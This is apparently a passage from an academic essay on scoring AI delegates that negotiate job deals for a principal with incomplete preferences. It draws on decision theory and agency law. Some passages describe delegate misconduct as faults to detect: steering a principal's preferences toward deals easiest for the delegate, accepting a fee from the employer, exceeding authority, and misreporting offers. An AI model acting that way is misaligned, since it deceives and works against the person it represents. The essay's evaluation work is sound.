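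One safeguard is to score the delegate only on answers that someone else collected. One objection is that no way of asking is neutral, as the beach study suggests. Another is that a good delegate should influence its principal when she lacks information. A rule against all influence would favour an agent that asks nine bare questions over one that explains the pension. Payne and colleagues propose a "building code" for measuring preferences, with guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct them. Such a code could require a delegate to describe both deals in full, give the case for each and keep a log of the conversation.

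The evaluator can also have an independent interviewer question a random half of the principals and let the delegate question the rest. A difference between the two groups' preferences wouldn't prove manipulation, because the delegate may have explained the deals better. It would be much more suspicious if the principals the delegate questioned consistently preferred whichever deal was easiest for it to get.

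## Building the evaluation set

Suppose the independent interviewer runs out of time halfway through. The principal's first two remarks are on file and put *w* between 2 and 10. The interviewer has also asked the principal about several amounts between 4,000 and 7,000. The principal couldn't say whether she would give them up, and a week later she still couldn't, though she was missing no facts. Nobody has asked her about amounts from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 7,000 to 10,000.

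The middle of the range therefore looks like an indeterminate gap. Near either end, she might answer at once or be just as unsure. The evaluator must decide which weights to use to score the deal.

The evaluator can admit every weight that fits what she has said, from 2 to 10 (the wide set), or only the weights that adequate questioning has left open, from 4 to 7 (the tested set). A third option is to allow the delegate more choices where her preferences are unsettled, but only increase the uncertainty of its score where she hasn't been asked.

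The choice matters if the employer offers A (100, 1) and a new deal F (93, 3), with a salary of 93,000 and three days at home. F pays 7,000 less than A for two more days at home, so it is the better deal when *w* is above 3.5. If the delegate signs A, an evaluator using the wide set finds no mistake, because some weights in that set are below 3.5. An evaluator using the tested set does find one, because every weight in it favours F.

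### Admitting every weight that fits

The argument for the wide set is that any narrower set involves a guess. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) criticize earlier methods that fit a single utility function to a person's comparisons. Many functions usually fit, so the choice among them is either arbitrary or left to the person, who would have to judge the shapes of the curves. Their method keeps every function that fits and produces two rankings. The necessary ranking contains the comparisons on which all those functions agree, and the possible ranking contains those that at least one supports. The two rankings converge as the person makes more comparisons.

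The wide set also keeps the evaluator from wrongly faulting delegates. If B beats C at every weight from 2 to 10, then it beats C at every weight in the principal's own range, which lies somewhere between 2 and 10. As long as her remarks are true, the evaluator will never fault a delegate for choosing either of two deals that she cannot rank.

That protection depends on which functions the evaluator considers. The formula used so far makes every day at home worth the same, but Greco and colleagues let the value of a term rise in any pattern. This matters for M (94.5, 2), the compromise that was not the best of A, B and M at any single weight. Suppose the second day at home is worth 7,000 to the principal and the third only 3,000. Both figures fit her remarks, and M is now worth 1,500 more to her than either A or B. An evaluator who allowed only constant weights would wrongly conclude that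 M could not be her best deal.

Sometimes no function fits her answers, as when she picks A over B but would also give up 7,000 for a single day. Greco and colleagues list three remedies from an earlier method: allowing more flexible curves, asking the person to revise her answers, or accepting functions that nearly fit. An evaluator who suspects an indeterminate gap can instead treat both answers as permissible.

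The main objection to the wide set is that it is too lenient. Before a person has compared any options, the necessary ranking contains only the pairs in which one option is at least as good on every term. Greco and colleagues call this relation "usually very poor", since most pairs of options trade one term against another. If the principal had told her delegate only that she likes pay and days at home, the delegate could sign A and turn down a three-day job at 99,000, and the evaluator could not prove that it was at fault. Her two remarks lower that salary to 96,000, and the tested set lowers it to 92,000. The delegate therefore has more freedom when she has said less, which gives a delegate that expects this scoring a reason not to ask what she prefers.

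### Admitting only what survives questioning

The tested set removes that incentive. Once the questioning is complete, a delegate can choose freely only between deals that the principal has considered and could not rank. If her range really is 4 to 7, the evaluator can fault the delegate for signing A over F, and the principal would agree.

But someone has to answer all these questions. Suppose the interviewer wants to find each end of her range to within 250, and halves the remaining uncertainty with each question. The lower end, somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000, takes three questions, and the upper end, somewhere between 7,000 and 10,000, takes four. Repeating them all a week later brings the total to 14. A job with four such terms besides salary would take 56 questions for those terms, even if the value of each term did not depend on the others. Greco and colleagues note that comparing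 whole options takes relatively little mental effort, which makes each question easier but does not reduce the number of questions.

Pini and colleagues point out that people also leave comparisons blank for privacy. The principal might know that she would give up 9,000 for a day at home because a parent is ill, and prefer not to tell an evaluator. She has a preference, but an evaluator who waits for her to reveal it may never learn it.

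When an interview is unfinished, using the tested set of 4 to 7 assumes that every weight outside that range is wrong for her, although nobody has asked her. If her range starts at 2.5, she has no preference between A and F, and the evaluator has wrongly faulted the delegate. The wide set can cause the opposite error, because it clears the delegate even if her range starts at 4. A defender of the tested set could avoid both errors by giving no score until the interview is finished, but this would also leave unscored all the deals for which the missing answers would make no difference.

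### Keeping two levels

The remaining policy is to describe her range and the evaluator's uncertainty about it separately. Similarly, Couso and Dubois observe that partial information about an ontic set, such as the languages a person speaks, calls for "a disjunctive set of conjunctive sets". If we know that someone speaks English and may also speak French, the set of languages they speak is either {English} or {English, French}. Levi also allows for a set of permissible functions that the person herself cannot fully identify.

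The closest precedent for a single decision maker is *ELECTREGKMS* (Greco, Kadzinski and colleagues, 2011). Its method collects all the outranking models that fit a person's answers and separates the conclusions that hold in all of them from those that hold in at least one. Each model can leave some options incomparable.

None of these works is about grading a delegate, so the definitions that follow are our own construction. A candidate is a set *U* of utility functions. It represents the hypothesis that these functions, and no others, are permissible for the principal. Let *D* be the set of available deals. A deal *d* is at fault under *U* if

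there is a deal *d′* in *D* such that *u*(*d′*) > *u*(*d*) for every *u* in *U*.

Signing *d* is then

- a certain fault if *d* is at fault under every candidate,
- a possible fault if *d* is at fault under some candidates but not all,
- an absent fault if *d* is at fault under none.

After the half-finished interview, the principal's range runs from *a* to *b*, where *a* is between 2 and 4 and *b* is between 7 and 10. Each choice of *a* and *b* gives one candidate range. Suppose the employer offers A and one three-day job with a salary of *s* thousand. The two deals are equally good at *w* = (100 − *s*)/2, so the verdict depends on where that weight falls relative to the range.

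| Salary of the three-day job | Weight at which it equals A | If the delegate signs A | If the delegate signs the three-day job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 96,000 | Below 2 | Certain fault | Absent fault |
| 92,000 to 96,000 | 2 to 4 | Possible fault | Absent fault |
| 86,000 to 92,000 | 4 to 7 | Absent fault | Absent fault |
| 80,000 to 86,000 | 7 to 10 | Absent fault | Possible fault |
| Below 80,000 | Above 10 | Absent fault | Certain fault |

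B pays 90,000 and equals A at a weight of 5. Every candidate range includes weights on both sides of 5, so A and B are an open pair whatever *a* and *b* turn out to be, and the delegate may sign either. F pays 93,000. If *a* is below 3.5, A and F are also an open pair, but if *a* is above 3.5, F beats A throughout her range and signing A was a mistake. The evaluator doesn't know which case holds, so signing A is a possible fault. Signing C when B is available is still a certain fault.

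An evaluator using the wide set would find no fault with A anywhere in the second row of the table, while one using the tested set would fault A throughout. The two-level set leaves those cases undecided until someone asks the principal. That is the right result for an unelicited gap, because not having seen the two deals doesn't mean that the principal permits both. If the gap is indeterminate, she has considered both deals and has no preference for the delegate to violate. So unelicited gaps should add candidates, and only indeterminate gaps should widen the set of functions within a candidate.

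### Which question to ask

The interviewer can also use the two-level set to choose which questions to ask. To settle the verdict on A and F, the interviewer only has to ask the principal which of those two deals she prefers. If she firmly prefers F, *a* is at least 3.5, and the fault is certain unless *a* is exactly 3.5. If she can't say, *a* is below 3.5 and there is no fault. If she firmly prefers A, she has contradicted her answers about amounts between 4,000 and 7,000, and the interviewer should go back to those. This one question, repeated later as a check, replaces the fourteen needed to measure the whole range.

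Asking whether she would give up 3,000 for another day at home would be less useful. If she can't say, *a* is below 3 and the delegate is cleared. If she says yes, *a* is between 3 and 4, and the fault remains possible but unconfirmed. A question about 8,000 would help to locate *b*, which has no bearing on A and F. Asking again about A and B would only confirm a verdict that is the same under every candidate.

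Pini and colleagues give a general version of this advice for group decisions. When the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two, the interviewer can ignore every option that has already lost and compare only the options whose status is undecided with the other possible winners. If A, B, C and F are on offer, F beats B and C at every weight, so only A and F still need comparing. The saving can be smaller. Ten deals still in contention make 45 pairs, and Pini and colleagues note that in some cases the interviewer has to ask about every pair.

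The stakes also affect whether a question is worth the principal's time. If *a* is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4, there is a one in four chance that signing A was a mistake. If it was, F is better than A by at most 1,000 at her lowest permissible weight, but by at least 7,000 at her highest. An evaluator scoring thousands of deals might leave this one undecided, but one deciding whether the principal should keep using this delegate has more reason to ask her.

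### The price of a three-part verdict

The two-level set gives a range instead of a single number, which makes delegates harder to compare. Suppose an evaluator scores 100 deals by one delegate and finds 10 certain faults and 25 possible ones. The share of faulty deals is between 10% and 35%. If another delegate's share is between 15% and 20%, the evaluator can't tell which is better. Either of the simpler sets would give one figure for each delegate, so the evaluator could rank them. But with the wide set, the first delegate would rank higher even if all 25 of its possible faults were real. The evaluator can narrow the ranges by asking about the possible faults, starting with those where the most is at stake.

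A more serious objection is that "certain" means certain only given the list of candidates. The list above assumes the questioning protocol was right to call the middle of her range indeterminate. If she has a hidden weight of 6, the evaluator has wrongly recorded a fault for signing A instead of B.

An evaluator who doubts the classification can add single weights to the list of candidates. Adding the single weight 6 makes that choice a possible fault. But if the evaluator adds all the single weights out of caution, almost every trade-off becomes a possible fault, and the evaluator can rarely clear a delegate that had to choose between two open deals. To avoid this, the evaluator has to trust repeated questioning to rule out some candidates. This policy needs fewer answers than the tested set, but it depends just as much on the quality of those answers.

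### What pooling loses

Putting the functions from all the candidates into one set would give the range from 2 to 10 again, which is the wide set. It would hide the difference between the comparison of A with B, which is open under every candidate, and the comparison of A with F, which may be open only because nobody has asked.

Pooling the candidates into one set can also hide a fault that is certain. Suppose the evaluator knows that the principal has one exact weight but doesn't know which, so each candidate is a single weight from 2 to 10. The employer offers A, B and M, and the delegate signs M. If each day is worth the same to the principal, A or B beats M at any single weight, so signing M is a fault whichever candidate is correct. The evaluator would miss this fault by using the pooled set, because neither A nor B beats M at every weight.

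Suppose instead that she has a permissible range that certainly includes every weight from 4 to 7. Neither A nor B beats M throughout any such range, so M is not at fault under any candidate range. The pooled set runs from 2 to 10 in both cases. An evaluator who kept only that set could not tell a deal that is certainly wrong for her from one she has no reason to reject.

Pooling can err only by missing faults. If one deal beats another under every function in the pooled set, it also does so under every candidate, so any fault found after pooling is certain. Pooling misses a fault that is certain when the better deal differs from one candidate to another.

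Pini and colleagues describe a similar loss. Because the complete list of possible group rankings can be very long, they also use a shorter "combined result", which records, for each pair of options, every relation that occurs in at least one ranking. They warn that this may lose information. An option can look like a possible winner because no single rival beats it in every ranking, even when every ranking places at least one rival above it. M is in that position when she has one exact weight.

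### What the delegate could not have known

M counts as a certain fault because the evaluator knows that some other deal was better for the principal. This is a judgment of the deal, not of the delegate. A delegate that cannot reach the principal could also know that a better deal exists without knowing whether it is A or B, and M can then be a sensible hedge.

The evaluator should judge the delegate using the candidates that were still open when it signed. The delegate could have identified a better deal only if a single deal beat its choice under every function in every one of those candidates, which is what pooling tests. If the wide set reflects the delegate's information rather than the evaluator's, it can therefore show whether the delegate passed over a deal it could have known to be better, though not whether the principal ended up with the wrong deal.

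Couso and Dubois recommend keeping an epistemic set together with the quantity it is about. Here, two agents have incomplete knowledge of one quantity, the principal's own range.

The evaluator may know more than the delegate did. Suppose the delegate signs A over F on Monday, when it has only the principal's first two remarks. On Tuesday the interviewer finds that the principal's range starts at 4, and already did before anyone asked her. The evaluator can now be certain that signing A was a fault, although the delegate could not have told from those two remarks that F was better.

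The delegate may also know a preference that the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the principal told her delegate by telephone that she would happily take F over A, and nobody kept a record of the call. The evaluator's candidates still include ranges that start below 3.5, so the evaluator can record signing A only as a possible fault, even though the delegate knew which deal she wanted. A log of their conversations would show that the delegate knew, but more questions about her weight might show only that F was better for her.

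An evaluator needs at least two entries for each deal, one for the verdict on the deal and one for whether the delegate could have identified a better one. A delegate that could not have identified a better deal from what it knew at the time might still have been able to ask the person it represents. In that case its ignorance is a weaker excuse, and the evaluator should record separately that it could have asked.

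### Confidence between the two kinds of gap

So far, each candidate either permits a weight or rules it out. But the principal may lean towards B without being sure enough to call it a preference. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) represents such leanings with nested sets of rankings. The larger the set in which every ranking supports a preference, the more confident the person is in that preference.

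For example, the principal's innermost range of weights might be 5.5 to 6.5, the next 4 to 7 and the outermost 2 to 10. B beats A throughout only the innermost range, while F beats A throughout the inner two but not the outermost. So she is more confident that she prefers F to A than that she prefers B to A.

The 2011 method of Greco and colleagues could produce such ranges, since it lets a person add her comparisons in order from most to least confident. Her firmest answers might put the weight between 2 and 10. Answers she is fairly sure of could narrow that to between 4 and 7, and her leanings could narrow it further.

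Hill then links confidence to importance: the more important a decision is, the larger the set of rankings a person should use. She should choose an option only if every ranking in that set places it at least as high as all the others, and otherwise defer the decision. Hill gives the example of a secretary who makes many decisions for her boss without consulting him, but would not make others in his absence, or at least not without his confirmation. Similarly, a delegate arranging a two-week placement might use the innermost range and sign B on its own authority. For a permanent job, it might use the range from 4 to 7, find the choice between A and B unsettled, and go back to the principal. If it can't go back, Hill's rule is to take the option in which it has the most confidence, which here is B.

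If the evaluator borrowed Hill's nested sets but not the deferral, the rule would lead it to find fewer faults in important deals than in trivial ones, because the larger sets used for important deals contain more open pairs. Yet the principal wants her delegate to take more care over important deals. Hill's theory avoids this problem because an open pair is a reason to refer the decision back to the principal, not permission for the delegate to choose either deal.

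The evaluator also needs to know how important the decision was and how much confidence a decision of that importance required. Hill treats importance as part of the situation, while the confidence required depends on how cautious the person is. A delegate could later defend almost any choice by understating the decision's importance, and a strict evaluator could fault almost any choice by overstating it. Getting both judgments from the principal before the negotiation starts would be fairer.

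Hill's account also raises a doubt about dividing gaps into two kinds. When someone is deciding and can't tell whether she prefers A or B, Hill thinks it makes little sense to ask whether she has a preference she doesn't know about or has none. Unlike a share price, a person's current preferences are not separate from her view of them. If Hill is right, the principal can't use introspection to tell the evaluator which kind of gap she has.

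But Hill limits this claim to people's own preferences at the moment of choice, and discusses the preferences they attribute to others separately. The evaluator is attributing preferences to someone else, and can classify a gap by how the principal's answers hold up under the questioning protocol, without asking her to inspect a hidden fact about herself. Confidence adds information that this classification leaves out. Two principals may both answer "can't say" twice, a week apart, and one of them may still lean clearly towards B.

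The two-level set can take account of such differences. Hill suggests extending the model to order incomplete rankings, as well as complete ones, by plausibility, and an evaluator could order the candidates in the same way. For example, if the principal quickly answered a few practice questions about small amounts, ranges that start near 4 might be more plausible than ranges that start near 2. A possible fault that holds under all the most plausible candidates would then count as more serious than one that holds only under an implausible candidate. However, Hill's order contains no probabilities, so it can't by itself produce a figure like the one in four chance that A was worse than F. That figure came from assuming that every value of *a* from 2 to 4 was equally likely, and an evaluator who uses such a figure should state the assumption next to the score.

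## Whether to penalize a delegate for settling an open question

Suppose the interviewer finishes and finds that the principal's permissible weights run from 4 to 7. By then the delegate has signed A (100, 1) without contacting her, when it could have signed B (90, 3). A and B are an open pair over that range, so nothing is wrong with the deal itself. The principal may still be annoyed with her delegate, for reasons that a score covering only the deal would leave out.

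### Five charges

She might complain that the delegate got her a worse deal than it could have, failed to ask her something, signed without authority, hid that it had made a choice, or chose to suit someone else. A delegate can do any one of these without the others. If she told it to check with her before accepting fewer than three days at home, it exceeded its authority by signing A without asking her, even if she would have picked A herself. Another delegate might have full authority to sign A but do so because the employer pays a fee for every recruit who comes into the office.

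Liu scores several such failures separately when testing AI negotiators. An agreement below the principal's limit counts as a breach of loyalty, and one made without her required approval counts as a breach of authority. Misreporting an offer to her counts toward a separate candour rate.

| Charge | If the gap is unelicited | If the gap is indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Worse deal | Holds if she would have preferred the other deal | Fails if both deals are undominated |
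| Question not asked | Holds if the likely gain was worth the trouble of asking | Holds if she wanted to make the choice herself |
| Authority exceeded | Depends on her instructions | Depends on her instructions |
| Choice not disclosed | Holds if the delegate kept the alternative from her | Holds if the delegate kept the alternative from her |
| Someone else's interest | Holds whether or not she lost anything | Holds, although she lost nothing |

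The kind of gap matters only when judging the worse deal and the unasked question. But a delegate that has never raised A and B with her usually can't know which kind of gap it faces, so it can't excuse not asking by pointing out later that she had no preference.

### Choosing without a ranking

The simplest penalty would take marks off whenever a delegate signs either member of an open pair. Sen's discussion of Buridan's ass shows what is wrong with that. The ass starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. It could reasonably have eaten either one without deciding, since both were better than starving. Sen argues more generally that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, and that an option that no other beats is then a sound choice.

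If both offers expire at noon, a delegate that chooses neither loses both, like Buridan's ass. Suppose the principal's current job pays 95,000 with no days at home, so its utility is 95 at every weight. Over her range of weights, A is worth at least 104 and B at least 102. The simple penalty would apply to accepting either offer but not to keeping the current job, so a delegate that learned to avoid the penalty would turn down both offers, even though either is better for her than the current job at every weight in her range.

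The standard rule of rational choice allows an option only if it is at least as good as every other, so it rules out both options when two are incomparable. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) thinks it should normally be permissible to choose either.

There are exceptions, depending on what else she has said. Let A⁻ be the deal (99, 1), and suppose A, A⁻ and B are all on offer. She prefers A to A⁻, calls A⁻ and B equally good, and can't rank A and B. She prefers neither A nor A⁻ to B, so maximality would let the delegate sign B. Bradley would not, because A rules out A⁻, and B is no better than A⁻ by her own account. No range of weights could produce these three answers, since they break transitivity, but Bradley doesn't think that makes them irrational. An evaluator who hears them should first use the questioning protocol to check whether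 she meant "can't say" when she said "equally good".

A delegate with two expiring offers still has to settle on one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe this situation with two rankings. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that she is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that she is wrong. The objective ranking usually leaves some pairs of options unranked, but the subjective ranking covers every pair because, as they put it, "eventually, a decision will be made".

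Gilboa and colleagues also imagine that the decision maker hires an assistant. She can expect him to see the logic of her objective choices, but she can't be certain he would make the same subjective ones. A delegate that picks A when the principal would have picked B may therefore have understood her fully.

In their model, the decision maker has one utility function and a set of probabilities. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability. The subjective ranking uses a worst-case rule, which compares the lowest expected utility of each option. The principal has the opposite problem, since the terms of the deals are certain and her values are open. The worst-case rule works less well for her because its choice depends on the unit of measurement. It picks A if value is measured in thousands of salary, where A is worth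 at least 104 and B at least 102, but picks B if value is measured in days at home, where A is worth at least 15.3 and B at least 15.9. Minimax regret, with salary as the unit, also picks B. A delegate can defend any of these rules, and an evaluator shouldn't take marks off because it would have used a different one.

Gilboa and colleagues compare their two rankings to criminal and civil trials. A criminal court that can't establish guilt acquits by default, but a civil court has no obvious default and must find for one side, perhaps on weaker grounds. The delegate that has to sign something by noon is like the civil court. The evaluator is closer to the criminal court, since it can default to recording no fault without evidence of one.

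### Whose choice it was

Sen also argues that the value of an outcome can depend on who chose it, which is a reason for a penalty. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he wouldn't rush to take it himself. He ends up in the same chair either way, but he doesn't regard the two outcomes as the same.

Suppose the principal would give up 1,000 of salary to choose between A and B herself. If she would have chosen A, a delegate that signs A without asking still leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 1,000, however she weighs pay against days at home. A score based only on pay and days at home would leave out this loss.

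Sen's guest, though, is happier when someone else decides, and the principal might feel the same about her job. She may dread choosing between her savings and her children's afternoons, and Arlegi and colleagues allow for people who find it unpleasant to face two options they can't compare. So chooser dependence supports a penalty only if the principal wanted to make the choice herself. The delegate or the evaluator can ask her about that before the negotiation begins, so that her answer can't be a reaction to the deal.

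### Unclear instructions in agency law

If nobody asked the principal what she wanted, the law of agency offers a standard for what the delegate could assume. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of an influential summary of American law. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so an evaluator can borrow its standard for software but can't call it the software's legal duty.

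Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to it that she wishes it to act that way. Section 8.09 forbids it to go beyond that authority. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* quotes in full, explains how the agent should interpret instructions. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, it must interpret her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to her.

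An agent also has authority to do what is necessary or incidental to its task. For example, an auctioneer may accept bids even if the owner of the goods never mentioned them. A note by the American Law Institute (2018) on a dispute over roof shingles quotes the rationale that someone who wants a thing done presumably wants the usual steps taken.

If the principal says, "Get me the best offer you can and sign it by noon," the delegate can't obey without choosing between A and B, so it has authority to choose. If she says, "See what they would offer," it has no authority to sign either. Her preferences are equally open in both cases. An open preference therefore doesn't by itself limit the delegate's authority, and we can't infer from clear authority that she has a preference.

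In another Open Casebook example, a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit cheques and believes that her authority stops there. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims. Under the test in section 2.01, she has no authority to release the photographer's claims, because she doesn't believe the photographer wants her to. A delegate faces the same difficulty when a contract with the agreed pay and days also bars the principal from working for competitors. The delegate may be free to settle the trade-off between pay and days but not to accept that restriction.

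The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) wrote that when an agent reads ambiguous instructions reasonably but wrongly, the principal must bear any resulting loss. Suppose she asked for "a good job with some time at home" and privately meant three days. A delegate that signed A might well have read her reasonably. A court has to decide who pays, but an evaluator also wants to know how well the delegate serves her. The evaluator can record that the delegate got her a worse deal without also charging it with exceeding its authority.

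Whether a reading is reasonable also depends on the circumstances. Section 2.02 has no separate rule on when to ask, but the context of an instruction includes how easily the delegate could have clarified it. A delegate that could have received an answer by text message in two minutes has less excuse for guessing than one whose principal was on a long flight.

Under section 2.01, authority is judged at the time of the act, so an answer the principal gives on Tuesday can't make Monday's signature unauthorized. Authority can also end before the delegate signs, because under section 3.09 it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If she writes halfway through the negotiation that her father has fallen ill and she will be looking after him, the delegate may no longer settle the question of one day at home on its own.

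### What settled it

Bradley observes that a person's preferences can explain why she did not choose certain options, but often can't explain why she chose one permissible option over another. Likewise, if the principal's preferences leave the choice between A and B open, something else made the delegate sign A. The delegate may have a habit of taking the higher salary, A may have come first in the employer's message, or the delegate may have gained something from A.

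Section 8.02 of the Restatement forbids an agent to acquire a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal, with no exception for cases in which she loses nothing. A fee for signing A is therefore grounds for penalizing the delegate, even if A and B are an open pair and the delegate goes against no preference of hers.

The principal can consent to such a fee. Under section 8.06, the agent must first act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts it knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgment, unless she already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Those facts plainly include the fee and the existence of B.

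Disclosure is useful even when there is no conflict of interest. A delegate might report, "They also offered 90,000 with three days at home. I couldn't tell which you would prefer, and I took the higher salary." The principal can then object while there is still time to reopen the deal, or give clearer instructions for the next one. She can't do either if the delegate reports only that it got her a good offer. The evaluator can check for such a report without knowing how she weighs salary against days at home, and whether her preference was unasked or unsettled.

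### What a question is worth

In Liu's benchmark, a delegate has at most ten turns, and asking the principal a question uses one. The simulated principal approves any offer at or above her current limit, so her answer gives the delegate permission to accept but doesn't show which acceptable offer she would like best. When a principal has a preference she hasn't been asked about, a question can also lead to a better deal, and the delegate can estimate how much better.

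Go back to the start of the negotiation, when the delegate knows only that *w* is between 2 and 10. Suppose it treats every weight in that range as equally likely, so that the expected utilities are again 106 for A and 108 for B. Without asking, it should sign B. If it asks, it can sign A whenever she prefers A. The value of the question is

E[max *u*(*d*)] − max E[*u*(*d*)],

where E is the average over the possible weights and each maximum runs over the available deals. The left-hand term is the average utility if the delegate always gets her the deal she prefers, which is 109.125. The right-hand term is the 108 it can expect from B. The question is therefore worth 1.125, or 1,125 of salary a year.

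The value depends on which deals are available. The table shows the same calculation for two other pairs, using F (93, 3) and C (88, 3).

| Deals on offer | Deal to sign without asking | Chance that she prefers the other | Average gain if she does | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 37.5% | 3,000 | 1,125 |
| A and F | F | 18.75% | 1,500 | About 280 |
| B and C | B | 0% | None | 0 |

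The delegate has to weigh these figures against her time and the risk of delay. Suppose the employer might withdraw both offers if the delegate waits for her answer, leaving her in the job worth 95. When the offers are A and B, asking is still worthwhile if the chance of withdrawal is below about 8%. She may also answer wrongly by mistake. If she does so 7.6% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from reversals in choices between gambles, the question is worth about 800 instead of 1,125. That probably understates its value, since people are more likely to make mistakes when the deals are nearly equal and a mistake does little harm. An answer about *w* may also help in later negotiations, so a delegate that expects to work for her again has more reason to ask.

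The evaluator should judge the decision not to ask by these estimates, not by how things turned out. If the delegate signs B without asking and her weight turns out to be 7, she gets her best deal, but the delegate took a risk it could easily have removed by asking. Suppose instead that it signs F because a question worth 280 didn't seem worth an interruption, and her weight turns out to be 2.5. She gets a worse deal, but the delegate was still right not to ask.

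Adding the two penalties would count some losses twice. Over many principals with weights spread evenly from 2 to 10, delegates that always signed B would lose their principals 1,125 on average, which is the value of the question they didn't ask. Delegates that always signed A would lose their principals 3,125 on average, with 1,125 from not asking and 2,000 from signing the deal with the lower expected utility. An evaluator can report both parts, as long as it subtracts only the total.

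### When she can't say

All of this assumes that she can answer. If there is an even chance that she can't, the question is worth about half as much. If she has already gone through the questioning protocol and twice said that she can't rank A and B, asking her again which is better for her will almost certainly not get her a better deal.

Even if she has no preference, the delegate can still ask her for a decision, with "Which shall I sign?" rather than "Which is better for you?" The value of asking is whatever she would give to make the choice herself, which might be 1,000, nothing, or less than nothing if she would much rather not think about it any more. If she decides, the evaluator shouldn't record her decision as a preference or use it to narrow her range of weights.

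She can also settle the matter in advance with an instruction such as "If I can't rank two deals, take the higher salary" or "Call me whenever it's close." The instruction gives the delegate both a rule and the authority to act on it, so it can sign by noon without guessing what she would want. But the instruction covers only the choices she had in mind. If she was thinking of salaries a few thousand apart, she has not authorized the delegate to choose between a job near her family and one abroad.

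When the principal has no settled preference between A and B, the delegate should lose marks for not asking her in two cases: when she had reserved the choice, and when the choice was important enough that a reasonable agent would have assumed she had. The size of the penalty has to reflect how much she minds not having been asked. It can't be based on the difference in value between A and B, because that difference runs from 2 in favour of A to 4 in favour of B across the range of preferences she might settle on, and none of those figures is her loss.

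### A series of permissible swaps

Choices that are each harmless can add up to a loss. Suppose the delegate has agreed to A in principle, and the employer suggests B instead. A and B are an open pair, so the delegate may accept. The employer then proposes replacing B with A⁻ (99, 1). B and A⁻ are equally good at a weight of 4.5, which is inside her range, so they are also an open pair and the delegate may accept again. She now has one day at home, as she would under A, but 1,000 less in salary.

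| *w* | Change from A to B | Change from B to A⁻ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 4.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | +4 | −5 | −1 |

At least one of the swaps was a mistake if she has one hidden weight. If the whole range is permissible, neither swap was a mistake by itself, but the two together still lost her 1,000.

Levi sees no duty to use the same function in separate decisions, so he would not object to either swap. He treats joint decisions differently. If someone must choose both bets on Ellsberg's urn at once, Levi finds all four combinations E-admissible. He can therefore accept betting on red and also on black or yellow, the pattern that troubles strict Bayesians, which pays exactly $100 whatever the colour. But if the delegate knows from the start that both swaps will be available, it is choosing whether to finish with A, B or A⁻, and A⁻ isn't best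 at any weight, so it isn't E-admissible.

So Levi's freedom may excuse a delegate that learned of A⁻ only after giving up A, but it doesn't excuse one that planned both swaps.

The series resembles the money pumps in the debate over transitivity. Bradley discusses a condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, that protects people from such pumps. It forbids any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. The principal satisfies this condition. She prefers A to A⁻ but doesn't rank B against either, so a trader has no such chain to exploit.

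She can still lose the 1,000. The usual money pump works on people who want to make at least some of the swaps and don't mind making any others, whereas she loses money only if her delegate accepts swaps she has no reason to want. Someone who thinks rational preferences must be complete can take this as a warning and tell the delegate to use one weight throughout, say 5.5. That is always possible, because Suzumura's condition holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all her preferences. With a weight of 5.5, the delegate would swap A for B and then refuse A⁻.

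The drawback is that the delegate invented the 5.5, and less drastic rules also prevent the loss. The delegate could keep the deal it holds unless a new one is better at every weight in her range. Gilboa and colleagues mention that statisticians often complete a ranking with a default of this kind, such as the status quo. Under this rule, the delegate would never have given up A. But if the employer had offered B first, the delegate would have kept B, so the order of the offers would decide which job she got.

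A more flexible rule is that the delegate must refuse any deal that is worse at every weight than one it has already given up. The delegate may then swap A for B, but not B for A⁻, because A⁻ is worse than A at every weight. It only needs to remember A, not foresee the second offer, and it can always comply by keeping what it has.

Critics can object that A is no longer available, so it shouldn't affect a choice between B and A⁻. A rule that counts A would require two delegates that both hold B to respond differently to the same offer if only one of them had ever held A. That looks odd as advice to a person about what to want next, and the principal may well have the freedom Chang defends to change direction even at a loss. But the delegate's two swaps don't express any change of mind on her part. She would be entitled to ask why it gave up 1,000 of her salary for nothing, and the delegate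 could not justify the loss.

The loss can exceed 1,000. Suppose the delegate swaps A for a three-day job at 86,500, which is the better deal at weights above 6.75, and then swaps that for a one-day job at 95,000, which is better at weights below 4.25. Both swaps are permissible, and together they cost her 5,000. A second such round takes her down to 90,000. In general, a round trip between one and three days at home can cost her up to 6,000, which is also the width of her gap as Karni and Vierø would measure it. The less settled her preferences are, the more an employer who has worked out the delegate's rule can take from her.

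### Single deals or the whole record

An evaluator who scores one signature at a time will miss all of this. The loss can also be spread over separate contracts. Suppose the delegate negotiates two part-time jobs for her. In one it gives up a day at home for another 4,500 in salary, and in the other it gives up 6,500 for an extra day. Each trade is permissible on its own if the value she places on a day at home is unsettled between 4,000 and 7,000. But if a day is worth the same to her in either job, she ends up with as many days as before and 2,000 less money. Refusing both trades would have been better whatever a day at home is worth to her.

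The sensible test is to add up everything the delegate did for one principal and compare the total with other totals it could have reached. This catches the two contracts and the swaps without requiring the delegate to commit to a single weight. The evaluator should fault the trade that completed the loss, and only if the delegate could have refused it. If the employer withdraws B and leaves only A⁻ and the principal's current job, the delegate should take A⁻, and the employer's change of mind doesn't make the earlier swap a mistake.

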